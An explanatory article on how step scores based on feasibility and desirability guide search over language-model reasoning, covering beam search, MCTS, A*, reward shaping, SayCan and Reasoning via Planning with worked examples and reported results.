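# Scoring reasoning steps in language models: how feasibility and desirability rewards guide search

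## Searching over reasoning steps, and what a step score has to judge

A large language model is a program trained to predict how a text continues. Such models often do better on problems in mathematics, logic and planning when they write out intermediate steps before the answer. If the model writes a single solution from start to finish, an early mistake spoils the later steps unless the model corrects it. The model can instead propose several next steps at each point, while a search procedure scores each one and continues from those that score well. The success of this search depends heavily on the scores.

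A step score is any number that a system attaches to a reasoning step to guide the search. It has to reflect both feasibility and desirability. Feasibility is whether the step is permitted, executable or logically correct at this point in the solution. Desirability is whether the step is worth taking, given the goal, the costs and the user's preferences. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023), by Hao, Gu and colleagues, introduced this pairing of terms, along with a method called Reasoning via Planning.

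### From one solution to a tree

When a language model solves the equation 2x + 6 = 10, the state is everything established so far, which at the start is just the equation. A reasoning step is one unit of the solution, such as subtracting 6 from both sides. That step produces a new state, 2x = 4, and dividing by 2 produces x = 2, which ends the solution. The whole sequence of states and steps is the reasoning trace. In other tasks, a step might be a sentence, a sub-question, a line of a proof or a physical action.

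The policy is the model that proposes the next step. It assigns a probability to every possible continuation of the current state, so sampling from it several times gives several candidate steps. The world model predicts the state that results from a step. A single language model can serve as both, with a different prompt for each.

A separate world model matters most when a step doesn't include its own result. If the step is the sub-question "How many tickets did the school sell on Friday?", the world model has to supply the answer in the next state, and it may get it wrong. In many systems, however, the step and its result are the same text, so there is no separate outcome to predict. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, describe the common set-up as one in which the state is the partial trace and each step leads to exactly one next state.

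The alternatives form a tree, with the problem at the root, a step on each branch and a finished solution at each leaf. Five candidates at each of six steps make 15,625 traces, far too many to write out for one school problem. The size of the tree also depends on how much text each branch adds. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) lists three common units: the token (the word fragment a language model emits at each turn), the step and the whole solution. Smaller units allow finer control but create more branches. They are also harder to judge, since a token such as "2" is rarely correct or useful by itself.

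### Allowed, and worth doing

Suppose the policy proposes three steps for 2x + 6 = 10.

Subtracting 6 from both sides gives 2x = 4. This is valid and useful, and one division remains.

Adding 5 to both sides gives 2x + 11 = 15. This step is valid too, because x = 2 still solves the equation, but it is useless because the new equation is no easier to solve than the old one.

Dropping the 6 gives 2x = 10. This looks close to a solution, since only a division remains, but the step is invalid and the division gives the wrong answer, x = 5.

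Subtracting 6 and adding 5 are both valid steps, so a score based only on validity doesn't distinguish them, even though only subtracting 6 helps solve the equation. If the score measures only how finished the equation looks, 2x = 4 and the invalid 2x = 10 score the same, and 2x = 10 ranks above the valid but unhelpful step of adding 5. Search should therefore use both validity and progress, whether they are scored separately or combined into one number.

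Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, make nearly the same distinction, calling the two properties validity and utility. A valid step contains no error, and a useful one contributes to reaching the correct final answer. They stress that neither property guarantees the other. Adding 5 is valid but not useful. In the other direction, a model that had guessed the answer from the question could write 2x = 10 and then x = 2, reaching the right answer through a wrong trace.

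Feasibility covers more than logic. A robot arm that already holds a block cannot pick up another, and a plan that tells it to do so fails even though it contains no false statement. A step can also misquote the problem, for example by starting from 2x + 8 = 10 when the problem gives a different equation, or use a number that nothing earlier in the trace explains. Lee and Hockenmaier classify these faults separately, as failures of groundedness and of coherence, but for a search they are all matters of feasibility.

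Explicit checks can often settle feasibility. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends them over judgements of plausibility, with examples such as verifying arithmetic, testing constraints, running a proof checker and replaying an agent's tool calls. An algebra program can confirm that 2x + 11 = 15 has the same solution as the original equation and that 2x = 10 does not. Desirability is usually harder to judge immediately, because it depends on what comes afterwards and on what the user wants. Dividing the original equation by 2 gives x + 3 = 5, which is just as valid as subtracting 6 and just as close to the answer, but a teacher may prefer subtracting 6 because they want pupils to clear the constant first.

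### Reward and value

Course slides from Vanderbilt University (2019) draw the standard distinction between reward, which indicates what is good immediately, and value, which indicates what is good in the long run. Here, reward means the score a step receives when the policy takes it, and value means the expected success, or the expected sum of later rewards, from a state onward.

To illustrate the difference with the equation, suppose each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward and a correct final answer adds 1. Assume also that after the step being scored, the policy makes no new mistakes but never corrects one already made. The starting equation then has a value of 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8, because solving it takes two steps.

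| Step | New state | Reward of the step | Value of the new state | Reward plus value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 6 | 2x = 4 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Add 5 | 2x + 11 = 15 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Drop the 6 | 2x = 10 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

All three steps have the same reward, so a search that used only the reward would have to choose among them at random. Their values differ, so a search can use them to choose. The change in value that a step causes, here +0.1, 0 and −0.9, is a third quantity called progress, which some later scores measure directly. Many systems avoid ties in reward by using a more informative reward, such as an estimated probability that the step is correct.

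If only the final answer counts, the value of a partial solution is the probability that a continuation of it ends in the right answer. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that this continuation value is the ideal score when the search commits to one partial solution and returns one completion of it. A system can estimate it by sampling rollouts, which are continuations from the partial solution to the end. If seven of ten rollouts reach the right answer, the estimate is 0.7.

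That number depends on both the state and the policy. A stronger policy might detect that 2x = 10 does not follow and go back, which would give the same bad state a much higher value. So value does not measure whether the steps so far are correct.

The probability the policy assigns to the text is another readily available score. Beam search over tokens typically uses the sum of the tokens' log probabilities. Hariri and colleagues point out that this score ranks partial solutions by how likely the policy is to write them, which does not directly measure whether they succeed.

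### Where the score enters the search

In best-of-N, the policy writes N complete solutions independently, a scorer rates each one, and the system returns the solution with the highest rating. If the scorer rates steps, an aggregation rule such as the minimum, product or average first combines the step scores into one number per solution. Because best-of-N discards nothing early, it keeps promising solutions with strange openings, but the policy also finishes every solution that went wrong on its first line.

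Beam search uses the scores after every step. It holds K partial solutions, samples several continuations of each from the policy, scores all the results, keeps the best K and discards the rest. In the example, with K = 2 and a score that rewards equations for looking finished, the search keeps 2x = 4 and 2x = 10 and discards 2x + 11 = 15. This does no harm because 2x = 4 is correct. With K = 1, the search might keep only 2x = 10, and no amount of later computation would recover the correct branch.

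According to Hariri and colleagues, a check can safely reject a partial solution only if every possible completion of it would fail. They add that learned scores generally can't guarantee this. Even a perfect validity check guarantees it only for some tasks, such as writing a proof in which every line must hold, where one invalid line makes every completion fail. When only the final answer has to be right, a trace with an invalid step can still reach the right answer through a later correction or a lucky guess.

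Best-first search also expands promising partial solutions, but it keeps the others in reserve. At each turn, it takes the highest-scoring partial solution on its list and replaces it with its continuations. If a branch starts to score badly, the search can return to one it left much earlier. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) cites formal theorem proving as a field that uses best-first search. Scores must be comparable across lengths, because a partial solution with two steps may compete with one that has nine. A sum of log-probabilities gives shorter partial solutions an advantage unrelated to their quality, because each added token can only lower the sum.

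Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows the tree over many repeated passes and keeps a running record of how they turned out. Browne, Powley and colleagues (2012), in *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods*, divide each pass into four phases:

1. Selection. The search walks down from the root through the existing tree, choosing one step at each state, until it reaches a state with steps still to try.
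2. Expansion. The policy proposes one or more new steps there, and the tree gains the resulting states.
3. Simulation. A rollout continues from a new state to the end of a solution.
4. Back-propagation. The result goes back up the path, updating the visit count and the average result of each step along it.

Selection has to balance steps that have done well against steps that the search has hardly tried. The usual rule is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", which Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*. They treat the choice at each state as a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, where a player must divide a limited number of pulls between the best machine so far and the others. In a common form, the rule works out a total U for each step available from the current state, and the search takes the step with the largest total:

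$$U(a) = Q(a) + w \sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{m(a)}}$$

Here a is one of the available steps, and Q(a) is the estimated value of taking it, normally the average total reward that earlier passes collected from that point on. We write n for the number of passes that went through the current state and m(a) for the number of those that took step a. The function ln is the natural logarithm, and the weight w sets how much the search explores.

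Suppose 20 passes have gone through the starting equation. Fifteen subtracted 6, with an average result of 0.8, and five added 5, with an average of 0.7. With w = 1, the totals are about 1.25 for subtracting 6 and 1.47 for adding 5, so the next pass adds 5 despite its lower average. With w = 0.2, the totals are about 0.89 and 0.85, so the next pass subtracts 6 instead. A step with no visits counts as having an infinite total, so the search tries every available step once before repeating any. Hariri and colleagues also describe a variant, PUCT, which adjusts the exploration bonus using the probability the policy gave the step.

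The formula makes MCTS sensitive to the scale of the scores. If every score is multiplied by ten, beam search keeps the same partial solutions because their order has not changed. In UCT, however, Q grows tenfold while the exploration term stays the same, so the search becomes much greedier unless w is adjusted.

Basic MCTS needs no step scores. It simulates random moves until the game ends and passes only the final outcome back up the tree. But with a language model, every rollout means writing out a solution, which can take too much computation, and random steps would seldom lead to a solution. Hao and colleagues therefore use step scores throughout. They give each new step a reward at expansion. During simulation, they sample several candidate steps at each state and follow the one with the highest reward, leaving out the parts of the score that are slow to compute. Back-propagation then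 combines the rewards along the path into Q, which guides the next selection.

Kocsis and Szepesvári's pseudocode computes the result for a step as its own reward plus a discount factor times the result of everything after it. With a discount factor of 1, this gives the last column of the table above. They also prove that, for problems of limited length, the probability of choosing the wrong first step falls to zero as the number of passes grows. "Wrong" here is relative to the rewards the search receives, so if those rewards favour dropping the 6, more passes make the search more likely to drop it.

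### Guiding one search, or changing the model

All four algorithms leave the policy unchanged. A score decides which candidates survive for one problem, and the system can then discard the score. Reinforcement learning, a form of training, uses rewards to adjust the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, so that well-rewarded steps become more likely in future. The literature calls both the search score and the training signal "reward". *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes rewards that temporarily guide a single search from rewards that lastingly change the model.

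A faulty step score can cause more lasting errors when it is used for training than when it only guides search. If the score favours 2x = 10 during a search, the user gets one wrong answer, and replacing the scorer removes the fault. If the same score is used as a training reward, the policy may learn to drop constants and would then keep doing so even without search.

A trained scorer, such as a process reward model that scores each step of a solution, can guide beam search without changing the policy. Developers can also train the policy on the high-scoring traces that a search finds. The score used to select those traces then influences every later answer, including those the policy gives without search.

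## Before 2023: Heuristics, shaped rewards and a robot planner

Planning programs scored steps decades before language models could propose them. Classical planning, the branch of AI that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal, mostly checks feasibility separately, so the score mainly measures desirability. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa et al., 2026) describes the standard set-up, in which each action has preconditions and the planner may use it only in states where all of them hold. For example, a robot arm cannot pick up a second block while it is still holding the first.

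### A* and the estimated distance to the goal

The usual score is a heuristic, a function h that estimates the cost of the cheapest path from a state n to the goal. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, combined this estimate with the cost already paid. Their algorithm, A* (pronounced "A star"), gives each state a total:

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

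Here g(n) is the cost of the lowest-cost path found so far from the start to n. A* is a best-first search that takes the waiting state with the lowest f at each step and stops when that state is a goal. If the reward of a step is minus its cost, then −h estimates value.

Their example was a road map, with the straight-line distance to the destination as h. Suppose one route passes through town A, 4 km from the start and 5 km by road from the destination, and another passes through town B, 3 km from the start and 8 km by road from the destination. The straight-line distance to the destination is 4 km from A and 7 km from B. A* gives A a total of 4 + 4 = 8 and B a total of 3 + 7 = 10, so it explores A first and finds a route of 9 km. Since 9 is less than 10, it stops without exploring B.

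The search can safely stop because no road is shorter than a straight line. A heuristic h is admissible if it never overestimates the cost of reaching the goal, so 0 ≤ h(n) ≤ h*(n) for every state n, where h*(n) is the true cost of the cheapest path from n to the goal. Hart and colleagues proved that A* with an admissible heuristic returns a cheapest path whenever a path exists, provided every step costs at least some fixed positive amount.

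For the main part of the proof, suppose A* is about to stop with a path that costs more than the cheapest one. Some state on the cheapest path must still be waiting, and A* has already found the cheapest way to reach it, so its g is exact. Its h does not overestimate the remaining cost, so its f is at most the cost of the cheapest path. That is lower than the f of the goal A* is about to take, so A* would have taken the waiting state first.

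The argument fails if h overestimates a distance. If h were 8 for town A instead of 4, A's total would be 12. A* would explore B first, find an 11 km route and stop, missing the 9 km route.

Admissibility alone doesn't make a heuristic useful. Setting h to 0 everywhere is admissible, but then A* considers only the length of the path so far. Estimates closer to the true remaining length generally leave fewer states to explore. Hart and colleagues also considered overestimating on purpose. For a town 3 km east and 4 km north of the destination, the straight-line distance is 5 km, and they suggest using 3 + 4 = 7 km instead. A diagonal road might be shorter than 7 km, so A* is no longer guaranteed to find the shortest route, but it usually still does and often explores fewer towns. The sum is never more than about 41% above the straight-line distance, so the route A* returns is never more than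 about 41% longer than the shortest.

Wei and colleagues list ignoring some of the rules as a common way to create admissible heuristics. Measuring straight-line distance, for example, ignores the rule that cars must stay on roads. In Blocksworld, a standard planning task in which an arm restacks blocks, each move can put only one block in its place, so the number of blocks not yet on their required support never exceeds the number of moves still needed. Reasoning via Planning later turned a similar count into a reward.

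Nobody can compare h with the true cost in every state of a large task, so proofs often use a condition on single steps. A heuristic is consistent if h(s) ≤ c + h(s′) for every step from s to s′ with cost c, which means that a step can lower the estimate by at most its cost. Pereira and colleagues explain that a consistent heuristic that equals zero at every goal must be admissible, because the estimate falls to zero along any path to a goal and can't fall by more than the path costs.

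### Why a language model's estimate is not admissible

There is no such proof when a language model rates a partial solution. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, attributes this to the model fitting its estimate to data, with no calculation from the task's rules to keep it below the true cost. Testing can't prove admissibility, because it has to hold in every state, including untested ones. If the model predicts six more steps when two would be enough, A* can pass over the best solution, just as it passed over town A. The model's estimate also has no known limit on its error, unlike the sum of the two distances.

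Hart and colleagues warned that an estimate will generally be inconsistent if it depends on something that varies independently of the state, such as a random variable. A score sampled from a language model is this kind of estimate, because the same question about the same state can produce different numbers.

Many language-model searches estimate how likely a partial solution is to succeed, where higher is better, while A* needs a cost, where lower is better. Sharon describes converting a probability p to −log p, which turns 0.9 into about 0.11 and 0.5 into about 0.69. This puts the scores in the right order, but it doesn't make them lower bounds on the remaining cost. *A\*-Decoding* (2025) defines the cost of a step as the drop in h, or zero if h rises. This guarantees consistency, but the search then minimises a cost derived from the learned score itself, and a low-cost solution may still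 be wrong.

None of the twelve set-ups in Sharon's comparison computes its heuristic from an explicit model of the task. Sharon says the same of ToolChain* and Q*, which run A* over language-model steps without A*'s optimality guarantee. *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\** (2025) describes a way to train neural networks not to overestimate the true cost, but Pereira and colleagues note that such networks can still do so. An exception is a heuristic that a language model writes as code, along with a computer-checked proof that it is admissible.

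Even a perfect h would not restore A*'s full guarantee if a language model also proposed the steps. The guarantee requires A* to consider every permitted step, but the model usually samples only a handful and may never generate the best one.

### Paying for progress without changing the goal

A heuristic scores states, while reinforcement learning and many versions of MCTS use rewards for steps. If the only reward comes with a correct final answer, most early attempts receive no reward and provide little guidance. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, a technique called reward shaping. These extra rewards can unintentionally change which behaviour scores best.

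In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm reported training an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal, a well-known case quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

The same thing can happen with 2x + 6 = 10 if we keep the earlier rewards of −0.1 per step and 1 for the correct answer, and add a bonus of 0.3 for every step that ends with only a division left to do. Subtracting 6 earns the bonus, as intended. But swapping the sides, from 2x = 4 to 4 = 2x, earns it again, and so does swapping them back. Each swap earns −0.1 for the step and 0.3 for the bonus, so the policy gains 0.2 every time it swaps the sides instead of dividing.

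| Trace | Original total | With a bonus for the state | With a bonus for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 6, divide | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Subtract 6, swap once, divide | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Subtract 6, swap ten times, divide | −0.2 | 3.1 | −0.2 |

The last column uses the remedy that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proposed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They give each state s a potential Φ(s), a number that can express how promising the state looks. A step from s to s′ then earns this extra reward:

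$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the shaping reward for a step equals the change in potential. In the table, Φ is 0.3 when only a division remains and 0 at the start and the end. The shaping reward is therefore 0.3 for subtracting 6, 0 for a swap, and −0.3 for the final division. A policy that went back to the original equation would also lose the 0.3, so going in circles would no longer increase its total reward.

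Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the extra rewards over a trace that runs from state s₀ to state s_N. The reward for the step that leaves sᵢ carries a weight of γⁱ, so the sum for three steps is:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)] + [\gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum telescopes. For any number of steps N:

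$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\gamma^i F(s_i,s_{i+1}) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The term Φ(s₀) is the same for every trace from the same start, so it doesn't affect how those traces rank. The term Φ(s_N) can change the ranking, because different traces may end in different states. If the potential is zero wherever a trace ends, Φ(s_N) vanishes and shaping shifts the total of every trace from that start by the same amount.

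Ng and colleagues proved that adding rewards of this form does not change which policies are optimal. For γ = 1, the theorem assumes that every policy eventually reaches a final state, after which there are no more rewards. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) also gives the converse from the same 1999 work, that no other additive change to the rewards preserves the optimal policies in every possible environment.

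Grześ shows why the potential of the final state matters when there are several possible final states. Suppose one has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Entering the first then brings 1000γ, while entering the second brings 100 + 10γ. For any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, the shaped rewards favour the first state even though its actual reward is lower. Setting both potentials to zero fixes this. The final potential should also be zero when a system cuts a trace off after a fixed number of steps, since the state where it stops is then the final one.

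The shaped total of an unfinished trace still includes the potential of its current state, which is how the potential guides a search. If γ = 1, each reward is minus the cost of the step, and Φ = −h, then the shaped total up to state n is h(s₀) − f(n). Ranking unfinished traces by this total gives the same order as A*, so the f of A* is a shaped cost.

A good potential is close to the true value of each state. Klassen describes a robot crossing a grid, where each attempted move has a reward of −1 and succeeds 80% of the time. The potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is −10 at eight squares from the goal. If the potential equals the value exactly, comparing the shaped rewards of single steps is enough to choose the best one. In the earlier example, where the starting equation has a value of 0.8, the original rewards are all −0.1, but the shaped rewards are 0 for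 subtracting 6, −0.1 for adding 5 and −1.0 for dropping the 6.

The theorem guarantees that shaping doesn't change the best policy, but a narrow beam search can still discard the right partial solution if a poor potential ranks it too low. This kind of shaping also can't express a preference that should change which solution is best. If a teacher wants pupils to subtract 6 before dividing, that preference has to be part of the original reward, because potentials that are zero at the end cancel out over a complete solution.

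### SayCan: useful and possible

Classical planners check feasibility against preconditions that someone has written down, but a robot in a real kitchen has no complete list of what will work. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) uses estimated probabilities of success instead. Its system, SayCan, connects a language model to a one-armed mobile robot with a fixed set of skills, such as finding a sponge or picking up an apple. When a user mentions a spilled drink, a language model on its own may suggest a vacuum cleaner, even if the robot can't use one.

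SayCan limits the language model's plan to skills that the robot has. Each skill has a short text label, and the system reads off the probability that the model gives to that label as the next step. A skill may still be impossible at the moment, such as picking up a sponge that is out of view, so each skill also has an affordance function, which estimates the probability that the skill will succeed from the current state.

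To combine the two numbers, start from the probability that attempting a skill makes progress on the instruction:

$$P(\text{progress}) = P(\text{success})\,P(\text{progress}\mid\text{success}) + P(\text{failure})\,P(\text{progress}\mid\text{failure})$$

Ahn and colleagues assume that a failed skill makes no progress, so the second product is zero. For the chance that a successful skill helps, they use the language model's probability for its label. This gives their factorisation:

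$$p(c_i\mid i,s,\ell_\pi) \propto p(c_\pi\mid s,\ell_\pi)\;p(\ell_\pi\mid i)$$

Here i is the instruction, s is the current state and ℓ_π is the label of skill π. The event c_π means that the skill succeeds, and c_i means that it makes progress on the instruction. The first factor on the right measures feasibility and the second measures desirability.

The assumption about failure ignores harm. A robot that fails to pick up a full cup may spill it, but the formula treats this the same as a failed attempt that leaves the kitchen unchanged. When two skills have the same product, SayCan does not favor the one whose failure would do less harm.

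The affordance is also a value, but for a much smaller task, such as picking up the sponge, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. So a value learned for one skill serves as the feasibility score in a longer plan. In the kitchen trial, only the picking skills had learned affordances. Their raw values v ranged from about 0.2 for an impossible pick to 0.5 for a successful one, so Ahn and colleagues rescaled them to (v − 0.2)/0.3 and clipped the result to between 0 and 1. They based the affordance of going somewhere on distance, and set it to 1 for putting an object down and 0.1 for ending the plan.

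At each turn, SayCan multiplies the two probabilities for every skill, and the robot carries out the skill with the highest product. The system then adds that skill's label to the prompt and scores all the skills again in the new state. The loop ends when "done" has the highest product.

Suppose a user has spilled a drink and the robot can't yet see a sponge. With invented probabilities, the choice might look like this:

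| Skill | Useful (language model) | Will succeed (affordance) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Find an apple | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |
| Done | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

Using the language model's score alone, the robot would try to pick up the sponge and grasp at nothing. The product is higher for finding a sponge first. Once the sponge is in view, the raw value for picking it up might rise from 0.23 to 0.44, raising the affordance from 0.1 to 0.8, and picking it up can then score highest. Multiplication also means that a skill needs both factors to score well. If SayCan added the probabilities, finding an apple would score 0.92 and picking up the sponge only 0.60, although an apple would not help with a spill.

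Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan with the language model PaLM on 101 instructions, in a mock kitchen where the robot had learned its skills and in a real office kitchen. Three people judged each attempt, and two had to agree that it succeeded. The planning rate is the share of instructions for which SayCan chose a suitable sequence of skills, and the execution rate is the share that the robot completed.

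| System | Planning rate | Execution rate |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan, mock kitchen | 84% | 74% |
| SayCan, real kitchen | 81% | 60% |
| Without the feasibility term | 67% | Not reported |
| Free text, matched to the nearest skill | 74% | Not reported |

Removing the feasibility term lowered the planning rate from 84% to 67%, which about doubled the share of faulty plans. Because the execution rates are missing, we can't tell how much the term helped the robot finish its tasks. The difference was largest for 11 instructions that tested whether the system took account of the current state of the robot and the kitchen. SayCan planned seven of these correctly (64%) with the term and two (18%) without it. For 15 plainly worded commands, the planning rate was 93% with or without the term.

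The language model mattered even more. The robot completed none of the tasks when Ahn and colleagues gave the full instruction directly to its control policy, and 9% when they matched each instruction to the most similar known command. In the full system, the language model caused 65% of the failures and the affordances caused 35%. On long tasks, the language model often ended the plan too early, for example after the robot had brought only one of two objects.

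SayCan chooses skills greedily, without searching ahead. Suppose one skill scores 0.45 but the best skill after it scores only 0.10, while another scores 0.40 and the best skill after it also scores 0.40. SayCan takes the first. A search that multiplied the scores over two steps would compare 0.045 with 0.16 and take the second. SayCan also can't go back and try the other branch, because the robot has already acted. If the skill fails, its label still goes into the prompt, and the language model plans the next step as though it had worked.

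## 2023: The four step scores of Reasoning via Planning

Reasoning via Planning (RAP) does its trial and error in text, whereas SayCan acts in a real kitchen. Hao and colleagues use one language model as both the policy and the world model, so a bad step wastes only computation and the search can go back and try another.

RAP uses its step scores to guide Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). After the last pass, it has to pick one reasoning trace from the tree. It could start at the root and repeatedly take the step with the highest estimated value, Q, or it could choose the leaf with the most visits, but Hao and colleagues usually got the best results by taking the trace from the pass with the highest reward.

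The reward in Reasoning via Planning assesses "the feasibility and desirability of each reasoning step". The paper gives four ways to compute it and uses a different combination for each task. It says the reward can express any knowledge or preference about the problem, though none of its experiments includes a user's preference.

### What each score measures

The score that takes the least compute is the log-probability the policy gives the step. It is useful when the model's first guess is usually good. However, it can't expose a mistake to which the model assigns high probability, and it adds little to ordinary prompting. *LLM Reasoners* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model writing a single solution already uses likelihood as an implicit reward, because it continues with probable text.

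Likelihood also depends on wording. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Exploration with Adaptive Gating for Efficient Problem Solving with Language Models*, give the example of two sub-questions, one asking how many pages Julie read yesterday and the other the number of pages she finished reading yesterday. Suppose each has a probability of 0.2, while one with a different meaning has 0.3. The third sub-question ranks first by likelihood, although the two about Julie's pages have a combined probability of 0.4. Such duplicates are common. When Lee and colleagues sampled four sub-questions for the first step of a school maths problem, they got only 2.3 distinct meanings on average.

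The next score, confidence in the state, measures how often the world model's answers agree. The model answers the same sub-question several times, and the score is the share of samples that give the most common answer. If seven of ten samples give 8, the confidence is 0.7. Disagreement is a good sign that the answer is unreliable, but agreement is weaker evidence that it is right. If the model misreads "four less than a dozen" as 4 in nine of ten samples, the wrong answer gets a confidence of 0.9. The score also doesn't measure whether the sub-question is relevant, since a model will answer "How many is a dozen?" the same way every time, even when the answer doesn't help solve the problem.

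For self-evaluation, the system prompts the language model with "Is this reasoning step correct?" and uses the probability that the next word is "Yes" as the score. The model doesn't have to write a critique, so this takes much less computation than sampling several answers. In a variant, the question is whether the step is helpful. Both questions rely on the model's ability to detect faults in its own output, which later researchers tested directly.

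The last kind of score is a task-specific heuristic, a calculation that the designer writes for one task. In Blocksworld, it compares the arrangement of blocks that the world model predicts with the goal. The comparison is exact, but the prediction may be wrong, and the heuristic measures only what its designer chose to include.

The RAP paper names feasibility and desirability together and then lists the scores without assigning any of them to either property. Any assignment is therefore an interpretation, including the intuitive one that puts correctness and confidence under feasibility, and helpfulness and goal counts under desirability. Likelihood is especially hard to place, since a step may be improbable because it is illegal, pointless or unusually worded. Lee and colleagues adopt RAP's reward and repeat the phrase about feasibility and desirability, again without assigning the scores.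 They even describe the probability of "Yes" to a question about usefulness as an estimate of confidence that the reasoning is correct.

All four scores rate one step at a time. Wei and colleagues call the evaluation lightweight because it uses only the current state and step, not the whole trace. However, if a fact is missing from the state, the scores can't detect that a step contradicts it.

### Blocksworld: legal moves, likelihood and goals met

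In the Blocksworld experiment, a step is one of four moves: picking up a block from the table, putting it down, stacking it on another block or unstacking it. The arm can hold one block at a time, and it can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Before scoring anything, RAP lists only the moves these rules allow in the current state. The language model then predicts what the chosen move changes, and the system updates the description of the blocks.

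Rules therefore mostly determine feasibility here, as in a classical planner, and the scores only rank the moves that pass the filter. But the filter depends on the predicted state, so an illegal move can get through if the world model wrongly predicts that a block is clear.

Hao and colleagues combine two scores for each legal move. One is the move's log-probability, which the language model computes after seeing a few solved examples. The other grows with the number of goal conditions that hold in the predicted next state, and becomes very large when all hold, so that the system selects a completed plan. In the published code, *RAP*, the name of a sample run includes an "alpha" of 0.5, which suggests that the two scores are weighted equally.

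The likelihood score was more reliable near the goal than far from it, partly because RAP gives the model only the current state and treats the remaining task as a new problem. The last two moves of a long plan therefore look like a short puzzle. The solved examples in the prompt would be too long for this shorter task, so Hao and colleagues removed the examples' opening moves. They report that this improved results considerably, especially on harder problems.

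One of the paper's own cases shows a weakness in counting goals. One of the two goals was to have the orange block on the red one. A plan written in a single attempt achieved this with its first two moves, which then prevented it from meeting the other goal. For example, if all the blocks started on the table and the other goal was to have red on yellow, the plan could not move red without first taking orange off it.

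| Move | Red first | Goals met | Orange first | Goals met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick up red | 0 | Pick up orange | 0 |
| 2 | Stack red on yellow | 1 | Stack orange on red | 1 |
| 3 | Pick up orange | 1 | Lift orange off red | 0 |
| 4 | Stack orange on red | 2 | Put orange on the table | 0 |

After two moves, both plans have met one goal, so the count doesn't distinguish them. But the arm can't pick up red while orange is on top of it. The plan that started with orange has to undo its work, which lowers the count from 1 to 0. A search that always took the move with the highest count would keep the wrong tower. Because the reward scores the state reached rather than the change, it also lacks the guarantee that potential-based shaping gives.

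RAP made the same mistake in its first passes on this problem, but later passes tried other moves and found a complete plan. A limit on plan length can also help, because it stops the search from following a detour for long. The sample command in *RAP* sets a maximum of four moves for the four-step problems. The orange-first plan in the example would need eight moves, so this limit excludes it. The limit also gives the search information about the solution's length.

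Hao and colleagues tested RAP with LLaMA-33B, an open model from Meta with 33 billion parameters, on 201 problems with at most five blocks. They compared it with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model sees worked examples and then writes one solution step by step. The last column below combines the three groups, weighted by size.

| Method | 2 steps (30 problems) | 4 steps (57) | 6 steps (114) | All 201 |
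|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, one plan | 17% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| LLaMA-33B, any of ten plans | 23% | 7% | 0% | 5% |
| GPT-4, one plan | 50% | 63% | 40% | 48% |
| RAP, 10 passes | 100% | 86% | 26% | 54% |
| RAP, 20 passes | 100% | 88% | 42% | 64% |

The row for ten plans counts a problem as solved if any of the ten works, and it shows that sampling more plans would not have been enough. With 20 passes, RAP raised the same model's success rate from 3% to 64%.

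The paper also emphasises that RAP scored 64% against 48% for GPT-4, then a much stronger model, a relative improvement of 33%. Almost all of this gain comes from the easier problems. On the six-step problems, RAP needed 20 passes to reach 42%, against GPT-4's 40%, and with ten passes it was well behind. GPT-4 also had to write a plan in one attempt, without a filter for illegal moves or a check against the goal. The comparison shows how much a search system can add to a weak model, but not whether the same system would help GPT-4.

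To find out which scores mattered, Hao and colleagues switched them on and off:

| Scores in use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Likelihood and goals met | 0.88 |
| Likelihood, goals met and self-evaluation | 0.91 |
| Likelihood only | 0.46 |
| Goals met only | 0.21 |
| Self-evaluation only | 0.14 |
| None | 0.02 |

In the last row, the search still had the legal-move filter and the world model, which don't depend on the scores. Without any indication of which legal moves were worth making, it solved almost nothing.

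Likelihood and the goal count work far better together than either does alone, probably because each makes up for a weakness in the other. The goal count shows whether a complete plan reaches the goal, but before the plan is complete it often gives several moves the same score, and 20 passes cover only a small part of the tree. Likelihood directs those passes towards plausible moves, but a plausible plan may still miss the goal.

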